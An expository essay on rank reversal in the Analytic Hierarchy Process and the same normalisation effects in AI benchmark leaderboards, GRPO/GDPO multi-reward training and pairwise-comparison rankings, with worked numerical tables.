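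Even a model that predicted shoppers' choices perfectly would not show how they ought to choose. Saaty calls the AHP descriptive and utility theory normative, meaning that it is about how people should decide. Schoner responds by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people avoid risk when a gamble is described as savings and seek it when the same gamble is described as losses. Tversky said the purpose of this research was to discover how intuition leads people astray. A seller planning a decoy needs a descriptive model and can check it against sales, but a buyer who asks for help with a decision presumably wants protection from the decoy.

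### What a criterion weight refers to

*Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Dyer, 1990) calls AHP rankings arbitrary because the method assumes that people can weight the criteria independently of the items being compared. For example, saying that location matters twice as much as size doesn't specify how much location is being compared with how much size. The distributive mode uses the column sums as those amounts, so adding an item changes what the weight refers to without anyone consulting the decision-maker.

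Schoner illustrates this with houses whose values on three criteria are already in the same unit:

| | Location | Size | Condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House P | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| House Q | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| House R | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

Location is worth four times as much as size in house P, but size is worth two and a half times as much as location in house Q. So we can't say which criterion is more important without specifying the houses.

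For P and Q alone, the sums are 24, 15 and 6. If the criteria have weights in those proportions, the distributive mode correctly gives P twice Q's total. If R is added and the weights stay the same, P's total is only 1.53 times Q's, and P scores 0.388 and R 0.358 although they are equally valuable. Changing the weights to match the new sums (44, 17 and 14) corrects all the ratios.

Harker and Vargas accepted that the ordinary AHP requires criterion weights that don't depend on the items. For cases where the weights do depend on the items, Harker and Vargas recommended the supermatrix, Saaty's more general method, in which the items also help to determine the weights. Schoner replied that the requirement would exclude the houses and nearly everything else. It is met only if every item's value is divided among the criteria in the same proportions, and a single criterion would then be enough.

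When the quantities are known, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Saaty and colleagues reply to Schenkerman's four-route example, described above, that someone who starts from measured lengths is "no longer free" to give the four stretches equal weights. Each stretch must be weighted by its share of the combined length of all the routes. The AHP then ranks the routes correctly, and the weights have to change whenever a route is added, which is what the critics want. Saaty proves that with these weights the ratio of two items' totals stays fixed, because the column sums cancel.

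Other criteria, such as comfort or beauty, have no unit and no sum to look up. The defenders treat a stated weight on such a criterion as a measure of importance in its own right. I think the critics have the better argument only if overall value is a sum of separate contributions, as it is for the houses. But the AHP also adds up contributions, and a weight without a unit still depends on the items, though it is harder to notice when that weight has gone out of date.

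### Tying the weights to the items

Belton and Gear proposed a different normalisation in 1983, and explained in 1985 that it would not produce reversals because the user also amends the criterion weights. Later methods build this adjustment into the questions the user answers. In referenced AHP, which Schoner and William Wedley introduced in 1989, the user compares totals across all the houses, judging whether their locations together are worth more than their sizes together, and by how much. When the list changes, the user has to answer again, or rescale the weights as Wedley and Wijnmalen do.

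The linking-pin method avoids sums. The user picks one item as the link, say house P, and gives it a score of 1 on every criterion. The question is then how much P's location is worth compared with P's size. The answer is four times, and the same goes for its condition, so the weights are in the ratio 20:5:5. House Q has a fifth of P's location value, twice its size value and a fifth of its condition value, so its total is

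$$20(0.2) + 5(2) + 5(0.2) = 15,$$

against 30 for P. Adding house R requires only comparisons with P and changes nothing else. If P is sold, another house can become the link, but the weights then have to be converted.

Wedley (2001), in *AHP Answers to Problems with Known Composite Values*, tested these methods on four objects, each made of three parts of known weight. Referenced AHP, linking pins and the supermatrix all gave the correct ratios before and after Wedley removed an object. The distributive mode was correct at first because Wedley had set its weights to match the sums. When an object was removed and the weights were left unchanged, it gave one object 78% of the heaviest object's weight instead of 80%.

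The test is fair for problems where value adds up, but it cannot show that value adds up in a given decision. The questions are also hard to answer. Most people can say how much they care about comfort, but not how the combined comfort of six flats compares with their combined rent. Linking pins are easier because the user only has to think about one flat at a time.

### Ideal mode

Saaty's side adopted a simpler repair, the ideal mode. On each criterion, it divides every item's score by the best item's score instead of by the sum of all the scores, so the best item always gets 1. Forman introduced it in 1993, according to *Ideal and Distributive Synthesis*, a help page for the AHP software Comparion.

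In Belton and Gear's example, A then scores 1/9, 1 and 8/9 on the three criteria, and B scores 1, 1/9 and 1. Adding these up (the weights are equal) gives B a lead of 2.11 to 2.00. A copy of B is no better than B on any criterion, so it leaves every score unchanged. But suppose that the newcomer is E, with scores of 18, 1 and 1. E is now the best item on the first criterion, which halves B's score there from 1 to 1/2 and costs A only 1/18:

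| | A | B | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 2.00 | 2.11 | |
| With a copy of B | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| With E, dividing by the new best score | 1.94 | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| With E, dividing by the old best score | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.22 |

A passes B, so Comparion's claim that the ideal mode rules out reversals is wrong. The ideal mode rules them out only while the best score on each criterion stays the same. Removing the best item can also cause a reversal.

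The last row shows Saaty's remedy, which is to keep the original best scores and let a newcomer exceed 1. This preserves the order of A and B, but it moves E from last among the three to first, because an item now receives the full weight of the first criterion for a score of 9 rather than 18. Keeping the old best scores also makes the result depend on when items are added. If E had been on the list from the start, the best score would have been 18 and A would have won. Two committees with the same items, weights and judgements could therefore make different choices because one of them heard about E later.

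The ideal mode has the same problem with criterion weights as the distributive mode. In Wedley's test, two objects weigh 17 pounds each, but the ideal mode scores them 0.658 and 0.638. It gives the right ratios if each criterion's weight refers to the best item on that criterion, which turns it into a linking-pin method with the best items as links. Wedley considers the ideal mode unsound without that change.

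Reversals also appear when someone splits a problem into pairs. In *Two new cases of rank reversals*, Triantaphyllou (2001) takes a problem with several items, ranks them two at a time on the same criteria, and finds that the results can conflict under the original AHP and some of its additive variants. The conflicts were very frequent in random test problems and some real case studies. A small example shows how they can arise in the ideal mode. Three items have these scores on three equally weighted criteria:

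| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| M | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| N | 4 | 1 | 2 |

L, M and N tie when all three are ranked together, but in pairs M beats L, N beats M and L beats N, each time by 2.25 to 2.00. The judgements are all consistent, and the circle arises because each pair has its own best scores. The distributive mode gives the same circle with smaller margins.

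### Multiplying instead of adding

Triantaphyllou proves that these conflicts cannot occur if the AHP multiplies the scores. The multiplicative version raises each score to the power of its criterion's weight and takes the product:

$$T_i = \prod_j x_{ij}^{\,w_j}.$$

Dividing all the scores on criterion j by their sum $S_j$ divides every item's total by the same number, $S_j^{w_j}$. The ratio between two items' totals therefore doesn't depend on what else is on the list, or on whether the user divides by the sum, by the best score or not at all. With equal weights, the order depends only on the product of the scores. L, M and N each have a product of 8, so they tie both in pairs and all together. In Belton and Gear's example, the products are 72 for A and 81 for B, and B stays ahead of A with D or E on the list. Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio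 Matrices*, derive the rule from a set of axioms and use it to resolve that example.

Saaty and colleagues call multiplication absurd because a small score on an unimportant criterion can produce a larger number than a big score on an important one. For example, a score of 0.2 raised to a weight of 0.1 is 0.85, while a score of 0.5 raised to a weight of 0.9 is 0.54. This objection fails because the method multiplies those numbers instead of comparing them, and a factor that is the same for every item has no effect on the ranking.

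Their other, stronger objection is that multiplication gives wrong answers when the true total is a sum. For Schenkerman's routes E, F and G, the products are 27, 81 and 160, so G ranks above F whatever other routes are compared, although F is longer (20 to 18). Multiplication also penalizes uneven scores, since an item that scores near zero on one criterion can hardly make up for it on the others. That may suit a decision in which every criterion is essential, but a user who adopts the rule only to avoid reversals also commits to valuing items this way.

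### Rating against fixed standards

The AHP also lets users avoid comparing the items with each other. In what Saaty calls absolute measurement, they compare levels of performance, such as excellent, average and poor, and give each level a number. Each item then gets the number for its level. In Saaty's example of choosing a city to live in, excellent job prospects count as 1, above average as 0.664 and average as 0.306. Bethesda comes first with a total of 0.650, followed by Pittsburgh with 0.562 and Boston with 0.512. Adding another city does not change these totals.

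Schoner uses this option to argue against the defence. An admissions committee that rates applicants against standards will not change its ranking of earlier applicants when more apply. If it compares the applicants with each other in the distributive mode, that ranking might change. Whether a student gets in could then depend on which procedure the committee picked, although the AHP allows both.

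Saaty replies that standards require experience. A drug regulator can have such standards, but a dying patient comparing a few experimental treatments probably does not. Even one remarkable restaurant can change a diner's idea of what "excellent" means. If the diner then revises the scale, old rankings may change, but this is a change of judgement and passes Zalkind's test. A more practical limit is that levels are coarse, so two items at the same level tie on that criterion even if everyone can see that one is better.

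### Closed and open settings

By the mid-1990s some defenders had accepted much of the criticism. Millet and Saaty (1996), in *Selecting a Synthesis Mode in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, report a consensus that both camps were right and that the AHP should offer both a distributive mode, which allows reversals, and an ideal mode, which prevents them. To choose between the modes, Forman and Saul Gass distinguish closed settings, where the items share a fixed total, from open ones, where they do not. They recommend the distributive mode for closed settings and the ideal mode for open ones, such as buying the best computer.

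Comparion's example of a closed setting is a new country that divides its gold among regions by population and economic potential. Suppose it has 100 tonnes and divides half by each criterion. Region X has 6 million people and region Y has 4 million, but Y has twice the economic potential. Y gets 53.3 tonnes and X gets 46.7. The government then includes region Z, which it had forgotten. Z has 2 million people and five times X's potential. The new shares are 39.6 tonnes for Z, 31.3 for X and 29.2 for Y, so X now ranks above Y.

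This reversal is reasonable. The order changes because the government set aside 50 tonnes for each criterion, and Z takes most of the gold reserved for economic potential. The fixed total alone does not explain the change, since the government could have made room for Z by cutting X and Y in the same proportion, which would have kept Y ahead of X. Each criterion's weight here applies to the total the regions share, so the column sum belongs in the calculation. Millet and Saaty also observe that a fixed budget does not by itself call for the distributive mode. A firm can score four research projects in the ideal mode and then divide its money in proportion to the scores.

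The distinction therefore settles the cases in which each criterion has its own fixed total to divide among the items. It also shows that someone looking for one best computer has no reason to let an inferior model change the order of the others. But the ideal mode can still change that order if the shopper adds a model that is faster than any so far. The distinction doesn't resolve scarcity in general, where the decision-maker has to say how much rarity is worth.

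Millet and Saaty (2000), in *On the relativity of relative measures*, again offer guidelines for choosing a mode. In the 1996 paper they had criticised earlier advice that based the choice on how similar the items are, because the same issues arise with dissimilar items. The choice should depend instead on whether an item's performance matters in itself or in relation to the others. One car owner may care about reliability because repairs are a nuisance, while another may not want to seem to spend more time on repairs than three friends do. They also separate advice from prediction, since a voter choosing a president may be well advised to use the ideal mode even if the distributive mode better predicts how people vote.

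Since the two modes usually give similar results, Millet and Saaty suggest that software should calculate both and ask the user to choose only when the results differ by more than a set amount. This saves users an unnecessary decision, but it also shows them which item each mode ranks first before they choose. Someone who already has a favourite can then pick the mode that puts it first.

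## The same arithmetic in composite AI scores

AI developers usually test a model on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and combine the results into one number. Benchmarks often use different scales, so somebody first has to convert the scores to a common one. If the conversion depends on which models are on the list, the combined ranking can reverse for the same reason as in the AHP. The problem also arises in training, where developers may score each response in several ways and add up the results.

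### Two benchmarks on one scale

Min-max scaling is a common conversion. On each benchmark the worst model gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion to their scores. Here are three models on two equally weighted benchmarks, and a fourth model, D, that arrives later:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 1.45 | 1.81 |
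| B | 70 | 62 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| D | 60 | 0 | | 0.00 |

D is no better than any other model on either benchmark, yet adding it moves A ahead of B. Without D, the scores on benchmark 2 run from 40 to 62, so B's 12-point lead is worth 12/22, or 0.55. Adding D widens the range to 62 points, so the same lead is worth only 12/62, or 0.19. A's 10-point lead on benchmark 1 is worth 0.50 with or without D.

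As with the AHP's column sums, each benchmark has an effective weight that depends on the list. The rules differ in what they divide by, and therefore in which newcomers can cause trouble:

| Rule | Divides by | A newcomer changes the weights if |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive mode | the sum of the scores | it scores above zero |
| Ideal mode | the best score | it sets a new best score |
| Min-max scaling | the best score minus the worst | it sets a new best or worst score |
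| Standard scores | the standard deviation | it scores almost anything |

The distributive mode would have kept B ahead here. D adds 60 to the sum on benchmark 1 and nothing on benchmark 2, so it would have shifted the weights towards benchmark 2, where B is stronger. The distributive mode also limits how large a lead a newcomer can overturn, a limit that min-max scaling lacks. Adding D, whose own total is zero, turns B's lead of 0.05 into a deficit of 0.31.

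Standard scores, which subtract the average on each benchmark and divide by the standard deviation, also reverse the ranking when D is added. B leads A by 1.26 to 1.15 without D and trails by 1.33 to 2.02 with it. A scale with fixed ends prevents this. If both benchmarks always run from 0 to 100, B averages 66 and A averages 65, with or without D.

### Mean win rate

Another way to combine benchmarks is to count how often each model beats the others, regardless of the margin. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, chose this method for a leaderboard in Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) because its tasks, which ranged from medical exam questions to translation, used different metrics that they thought it dubious to average. Their measure, the mean win rate, is the share of other models that a model outscores on a task, averaged over the tasks. Liang and colleagues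 acknowledged that it depends on the full set of models and means little in isolation.

A model in place $r$ among $M$ models beats $M-r$ of the other $M-1$. Its win rate on that task is therefore

$$1-\frac{r-1}{M-1},$$

and averaging over tasks gives the same order as averaging the places, as *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, shows. Mean win rate thus adds up places, which is how Bobek fell behind Bonaly in the skating. On each task, A's lead over B is the number of places between them. A newcomer that finishes between them widens the lead, while one that finishes above or below both leaves it alone.

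This makes mean win rate less vulnerable than min-max scaling to the addition of a very weak model. In the example above, A and B tie because each beats the other on one benchmark and both beat C on both benchmarks. They still tie after D is added, because D scores below them on both benchmarks.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example in which a newcomer does matter. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and separate cardinal benchmarks, which average the scores, from ordinal ones, which use only each task's ranking. Three models compete on nine tasks, and then model 4 joins:

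| | Ranking without model 4 | Ranking with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Tasks 5–7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Tasks 8–9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 is added, models 1 and 2 are tied at ten wins each. Both beat model 4 on tasks 1–4 and 8–9, but only model 2 beats it on tasks 5–7, so adding model 4 puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives 17 for model 1, which doesn't match the rankings.) Nobody looking for the best model would pick model 4, because it never beats model 2.

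Adding model 4 only breaks a tie here, but a small change to the example produces a full reversal. Suppose that model 1 also beats model 3 on task 7, where model 4 still comes second. Model 1 then leads model 2 by 11 wins to 10 before model 4 is added, and trails by 17 to 19 afterwards. Zhang and Hardt use Arrow's theorem to argue that no ordinal benchmark can rule out such effects without giving up some other basic requirement.

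### How unstable real benchmarks are

Zhang and Hardt also measured the effect on eleven ordinal benchmarks: three from HELM, seven from HEIM (a related project for image generators) and one for code. For each benchmark, they ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then searched the remaining 80% for the group whose addition would change that ranking the most. They called the size of this change the benchmark's sensitivity. They measured it both as the share of pairs that swapped order and as the largest change in any one model's rank, expressed as a fraction of the largest change possible.

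On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved at least 50% of the way from one end of the ranking to the other. On a HEIM benchmark for aesthetics, 40% of the pairs also swapped order. These percentages can reflect small changes because the rankings include only the top 20% of models. HEIM had 26 models, so its top group has about five, where a 50% move is two places and 40% of the pairs is four out of ten. HELM had 67 models, so its top group has 13, and a 50% move would be six places.

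The search also looked for the worst case, so the figures show how far a carefully chosen group of weaker models could move the leaders. A typical new entry would presumably move them much less. The search is approximate, though, and may have missed larger changes.

A cardinal benchmark that averages raw scores cannot have a rank reversal, because a new model doesn't affect anyone else's average. For seven of these, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GLUE (language understanding), Zhang and Hardt therefore tested a different change. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers stays intact, a model's score $s$ becomes

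$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha)p,$$

where $p$ is the score on the randomised part and is the same for every model. The order on the task stays the same, but all the gaps shrink by the factor $\alpha$. In an average over tasks, this amounts to multiplying the task's weight by $\alpha$.

The noise therefore affects a cardinal benchmark in the same way that a new item affects an AHP ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 100 models and six tasks, more than half of all pairs of models swapped order, and one model moved about 85 places. But the search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly deletes the task. I would not call that an irrelevant change, since a benchmark without its mathematics questions measures something else. The milder version is more informative. With at least half of the answers intact on every task, 13% of the pairs still swapped, and one model moved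 about 45 places.

The main finding is that sensitivity rises with diversity, which is the extent to which tasks disagree about the ranking. For $n$ tasks and $m$ models, Zhang and Hardt define diversity as

$$1-\frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)}.$$

$\Sigma$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of places over all tasks and the average total. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. Among the cardinal benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of swapped pairs. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 0.11, compared with 0.82 and 0.54 for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

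Some relationship between diversity and instability is unavoidable. If all tasks rank two models the same way, no change of weights can swap them, just as Belton and Gear's example needs criteria that disagree about A and B. A designer could remove the instability by using only tasks that agree, but then there would be little reason to have more than one. The correlation was weaker among the ordinal benchmarks, at 0.61, and Zhang and Hardt had to estimate some missing scores to calculate diversity. Their research group released the measures as software, *BenchBench* (2024), for testing other benchmarks.

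### Why HELM changed its method

In a March 2025 post introducing a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, announced that it would rank models by their mean score instead of their mean win rate, because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and because small changes in scores can invert ranks. For example, if five models are within half a point of each other on one task, a gain of half a point can lift the last of them four places. This raises its win rate on that task as much as overtaking four models spread over 40 points would.

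The new leaderboard combines five benchmarks. Four already had scores between 0 and 1. The fifth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, and HELM rescales the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. Because these endpoints don't depend on the models' scores, adding a model can't change the order of the others. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and no longer adds evaluations to its leaderboards, so its older win-rate rankings should not gain new models either.

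A mean score is still sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the new leaderboard with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its high score on one benchmark, the mathematics test Omni-MATH. Claude was best on two of the other four. Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested ten public leaderboards for this sensitivity, comparing up to 20 top models in pairs. A comparison failed if the model with the better mean won on 60% of the datasets or fewer, if its lead was tiny compared with the variation across datasets, or if removing a fifth of the datasets or fewer could overturn the result. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one test. Adding more tasks did not help on MMLU, where the failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57.

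Mean scores also make it easier to cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put that model first. They did this for every model on two leaderboards and took the median:

| | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 44.5 |
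| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 22 |

A likely explanation is that a model trained on the test can gain 40 or 50 points on a task, and all of them count towards its mean score. Under mean win rate, it can gain no more than first place on that task. Gordienko and colleagues keep the set of competing models fixed, so their result doesn't cover a developer who enters extra models to change other models' rankings. This would affect mean win rates but not mean scores.

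So neither rule is better in every respect, and the field has not settled on one. MTEB, a leaderboard for text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), seems to have moved in the opposite direction from HELM. Zhang and Hardt classed it as a cardinal benchmark in 2024, but Gordienko and colleagues report that it uses the Borda count, which gives the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) finds that win rate, average rank and Elo give nearly identical orders on TabArena, which ranks models for tabular data.

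### Several rewards for one response

In training, the compared set can be a handful of responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model write a group of responses and gives each a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

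using the mean and standard deviation of the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

With a single reward, this conversion can't reorder the responses, because it subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by the same positive number. It can still distort the gaps between rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the conversion keeps only the sign of the difference.

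Developers often want several things at once, such as a correct answer in the right format. The usual approach is to add the rewards and then apply GRPO to the sum, which also keeps the order. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that it discards information. Suppose that there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. A response that earns both rewards gets an advantage of 0.71 over one that earns neither, and so does a response that earns only one. Their method scales each reward separately within the group and then adds up the results:

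$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is response i's score on reward $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reward. The response with both rewards now gets 1.41, and the one with a single reward still gets 0.71. A last step rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, which doesn't affect their order.

Other developers scale each reward separately so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger. *LightningRL* (2026) does this to make a language model both accurate and fast, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses GDPO itself.

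But these are standard scores added across several rewards, so the effective weight of each reward is $w_k/\text{std}(r_k)$, which depends on the group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two responses with the same total reward can therefore get different advantages. The order of two responses can also change. Suppose the first table in this section lists four responses with two rewards each. With the formula that Liu and colleagues use for the standard deviation, B has a higher advantage than A in a group with A and C, by 1.03 to 0.94. If D joins the group, A has the higher advantage, by 1.75 to 1.15. GRPO applied to the summed rewards would put B first in both groups.

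The same thing can happen when rewards are only 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of the group earns such a reward, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is largest when half of the responses succeed, so a reward that nearly every response earns, or hardly any, gets a larger effective weight. Suppose the developer gives correctness a weight of 1.25 and format a weight of 1. Response P is correct but badly formatted, and response Q is wrong but well formatted. They appear in two different groups of eight:

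| | Correct | Well formatted | Value of being correct | Value of good format | Higher advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2.50 | 2.00 | P |
| Group 2 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2.50 | 3.02 | Q |

The developer said that correctness matters more, but in the second group the wrong answer gets the higher advantage. Only the six responses other than P and Q differ between the two groups. In both examples I applied the formula to invented numbers, so these are not results from Liu and colleagues.

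Dyer's criticism of the AHP applies here too, because the weight of 1.25 doesn't specify how much correctness is being compared with how much formatting. In GDPO, the weight compares one standard deviation of each, and the size of a standard deviation changes from group to group. Some of the resulting reversals will cancel out because training averages over thousands of groups, whereas a committee using the AHP makes only one choice. The effect of $p$ won't cancel out, because $p$ follows the model's success rate. As the model learns the format, the few remaining failures are penalized more and more heavily, until every response in a group succeeds and the format reward has no effect.

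That may even be useful, since GDPO did better than GRPO when Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher with GDPO. The researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which still keeps the order of the summed rewards. In the tool-calling task, models trained this way matched GDPO's gains in correctness but never learned the format reliably. These experiments compare only the finished models, so they don't show how often two responses swapped places or whether the swaps did any harm.

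Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights often fails to make a model prioritise the harder goal. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, for example by giving credit for format only if the answer is correct. This would also prevent the reversal between P and Q. Q would earn nothing for its format, so P would be better on correctness and equal on format, and would rank ahead of Q with any positive weights.

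## Reversals inside a single table of inconsistent judgements

The reversals so far came from adding up scores on several criteria, benchmarks or rewards. A single table of pairwise comparisons can also produce one if the comparisons are inconsistent. Suppose a judge rates A 1.2 times as good as B, A twice as good as C, and B three times as good as C. Without C, A leads. With C, the geometric means of the rows put B ahead:

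| | A | B | C | Row mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.339 | 0.412 |
| B | 0.833 | 1 | 3 | 1.357 | 0.418 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.170 |

The judge still prefers A to B. Normalisation does not cause this reversal, because dividing the row means by their sum leaves their ratios unchanged. Multiplying across criteria, which prevented Belton and Gear's reversal, would not prevent this one, because there is only one criterion.

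### How a third item affects the other two

Under the geometric mean, the ratio of two scores $w_i$ and $w_j$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \log\frac{c_{ik}}{c_{jk}}.$$

Each term uses item k to estimate how much better i is than j. The judge rated A twice as good as C and B three times as good as C, so the estimate through C is that A is two-thirds as good as B. The terms for k = i and k = j both equal the direct judgement, so it counts twice. In the example, the result is the geometric mean of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.67, or 0.987.

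If the comparisons are consistent, the estimate from any third item equals the direct judgement of two items, so adding a third item doesn't change their ratio. Otherwise, each third item moves the ratio towards its own estimate. With n items, the direct judgement has a weight of 2/n, which is only a tenth in a table of 20 items such as NASA's list of habitat features.

Copies behave differently here than in Belton and Gear's example. A copy of either A or B adds another estimate of 1.2, which would put A back in front. A copy of C adds another estimate of 0.67, which favours B. If the judge had rated A 1.3 times as good as B, A would have led the original table, but adding a copy of C would have put B ahead.

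*Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) explains that the method finds the consistent table closest to the judge's own, measured by squared differences between logarithms. In the example, the judgements on A and B and on B and C imply that A is 3.6 times as good as C, but the judge put the ratio at 2. The method spreads this discrepancy, a factor of 1.8, evenly over the three judgements. Each changes by a factor of 1.22, which is enough to reverse the preference of 1.2 but not those of 2 and 3.

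The same can happen with real data. In *Revenue allocation in Formula One*, Petróczy and Csató (2019) counted how often each team's cars finished ahead of every other team's in the 2014 season, and filled the table with the ratios of wins to losses. Sauber beat Marussia by 44 to 28, yet the geometric mean over all eleven teams puts Marussia about 5% ahead. The main reason is McLaren, which beat Sauber by 70 to 2 but Marussia by only 69 to 7. Compared through McLaren, Marussia is therefore 3.6 times as good as Sauber. Leaving McLaren out puts Sauber about 8% ahead. Two more wins and two fewer losses against McLaren would also have put Sauber ahead, so chance matters too.

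Petróczy and Csató cite a theorem of Saaty and Vargas that limits when two items can swap places. If one item does at least as well as another in every column of the table, it also scores at least as high. Force India did better than Toro Rosso against every team, so a new team could reverse their order only if Toro Rosso did better against it than Force India did.

### Should the third item count?

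If the judgements are noisy measurements of fixed ratios, then C provides useful evidence about A and B. If the errors are also independent and have the same variance on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean for n items estimates the ratio of A to B with 2/n times the variance of the direct judgement, so adding C to the comparison cuts the variance by a third. A reversal may then correct a mistake, unlike Belton and Gear's reversal, where the judgements were consistent.

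But the judgements may be inconsistent because the judge uses different criteria for different pairs, rather than because of noise. A diner might compare two Italian restaurants by their food, and compare each of them with a burger bar mainly by price. The indirect comparison through the burger bar then gives little information about which Italian restaurant has the better food, and adding more burger bars would make the problem worse.

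Another option is to choose scores that agree with every direct preference. In the example, scores of 3.6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C do this. They match the judgements on A and B and on B and C exactly, but make A 3.6 times as good as C instead of twice as good. In *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, Furtado and Johnson (2026) show that, for tables without ties, such scores exist exactly when the preferences contain no cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A). Some of these scores are also efficient, meaning that no other scores match every judgement at least as well and at least one better. *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation* (2024) has the same aim.

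If a ranking follows every direct preference, removing an item doesn't change the order of the others, because the preferences between them stay the same. However, such a ranking must place A above B even when the direct preference for A is weak and there is strong indirect evidence for B. If the preferences form a cycle, every strict ranking contradicts at least one of them.

Another option is to keep the existing scores fixed when adding an item. Furtado and Johnson give a condition under which the result stays efficient. If A and B have scores of 1.2 and 1, C can have any score from 0.33 (the estimate from its comparison with B) to 0.6 (the estimate from its comparison with A). However, the ranking may then depend on which items came first. If B and C had come first, with scores of 3 and 1, the estimates for A would be 3.6 and 2. Their geometric mean is 2.7, which would put A behind B.

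### When the strength of the preferences changes

Saaty's eigenvector adds the estimates instead of multiplying them, so with four or more items the ranking can depend on which number stands for "better".

Mazurek and Calvo illustrate this with six of the features that NASA's astronauts compared for the Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. The astronauts said only whether one feature was more important than another, less important or equally important. NASA's manual turned "more important" into a 2, but it could have used another number, S:

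| | Toilet | Galley | Room table | Trash removal | Trash storage | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional toilet (WCS) | 1 | S | S | 1 | S | 1 |
| Additional galley | 1/S | 1 | S | S | 1 | S |
| Room table | 1/S | 1/S | 1 | S | 1 | S |
| Trash removal | 1 | 1/S | 1/S | 1 | S | S |
| Trash storage | 1/S | 1 | 1 | 1/S | 1 | S |
| Interface | 1 | 1/S | 1/S | 1/S | 1/S | 1 |

With S = 2, the eigenvector puts trash removal just ahead of the room table, by 0.163 to 0.162. With S = 6, the room table leads by 0.146 to 0.137. The order switches between S = 3 and S = 4. Under the geometric mean, the two tie for every value of S, because each has two wins, two losses and a tie, so the entries in its row multiply to 1.

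No feature enters or leaves the table, but the cause is again the way other items affect a pair's scores. In the eigenvector, a win adds S times the score of the beaten item, a tie adds that item's score once, and a loss adds 1/S times the score. Both features beat the interface and lose to the galley, so those comparisons cancel out. The rest add up as follows, before rescaling:

| Contribution from | Room table, S = 2 | Trash removal, S = 2 | Room table, S = 6 | Trash removal, S = 6 |
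|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.057 | 0.340 |
| Itself and the other of the two | 0.488 | 0.244 | 0.968 | 0.161 |
| Trash storage | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.086 | 0.516 |
| Total | 0.742 | 0.753 | 1.111 | 1.017 |

Trash removal ties with the toilet, the top item, while the room table loses to it. But the room table's win over trash removal adds more to its score than trash removal gains from beating the lower-scoring trash storage. When S is small, trash removal ranks higher because of its tie with the toilet. As S grows, wins count for more compared with ties, and the room table moves ahead. The astronauts had rated the room table above trash removal, so for these six features NASA's choice of S = 2 produces an order that contradicts their direct judgement.

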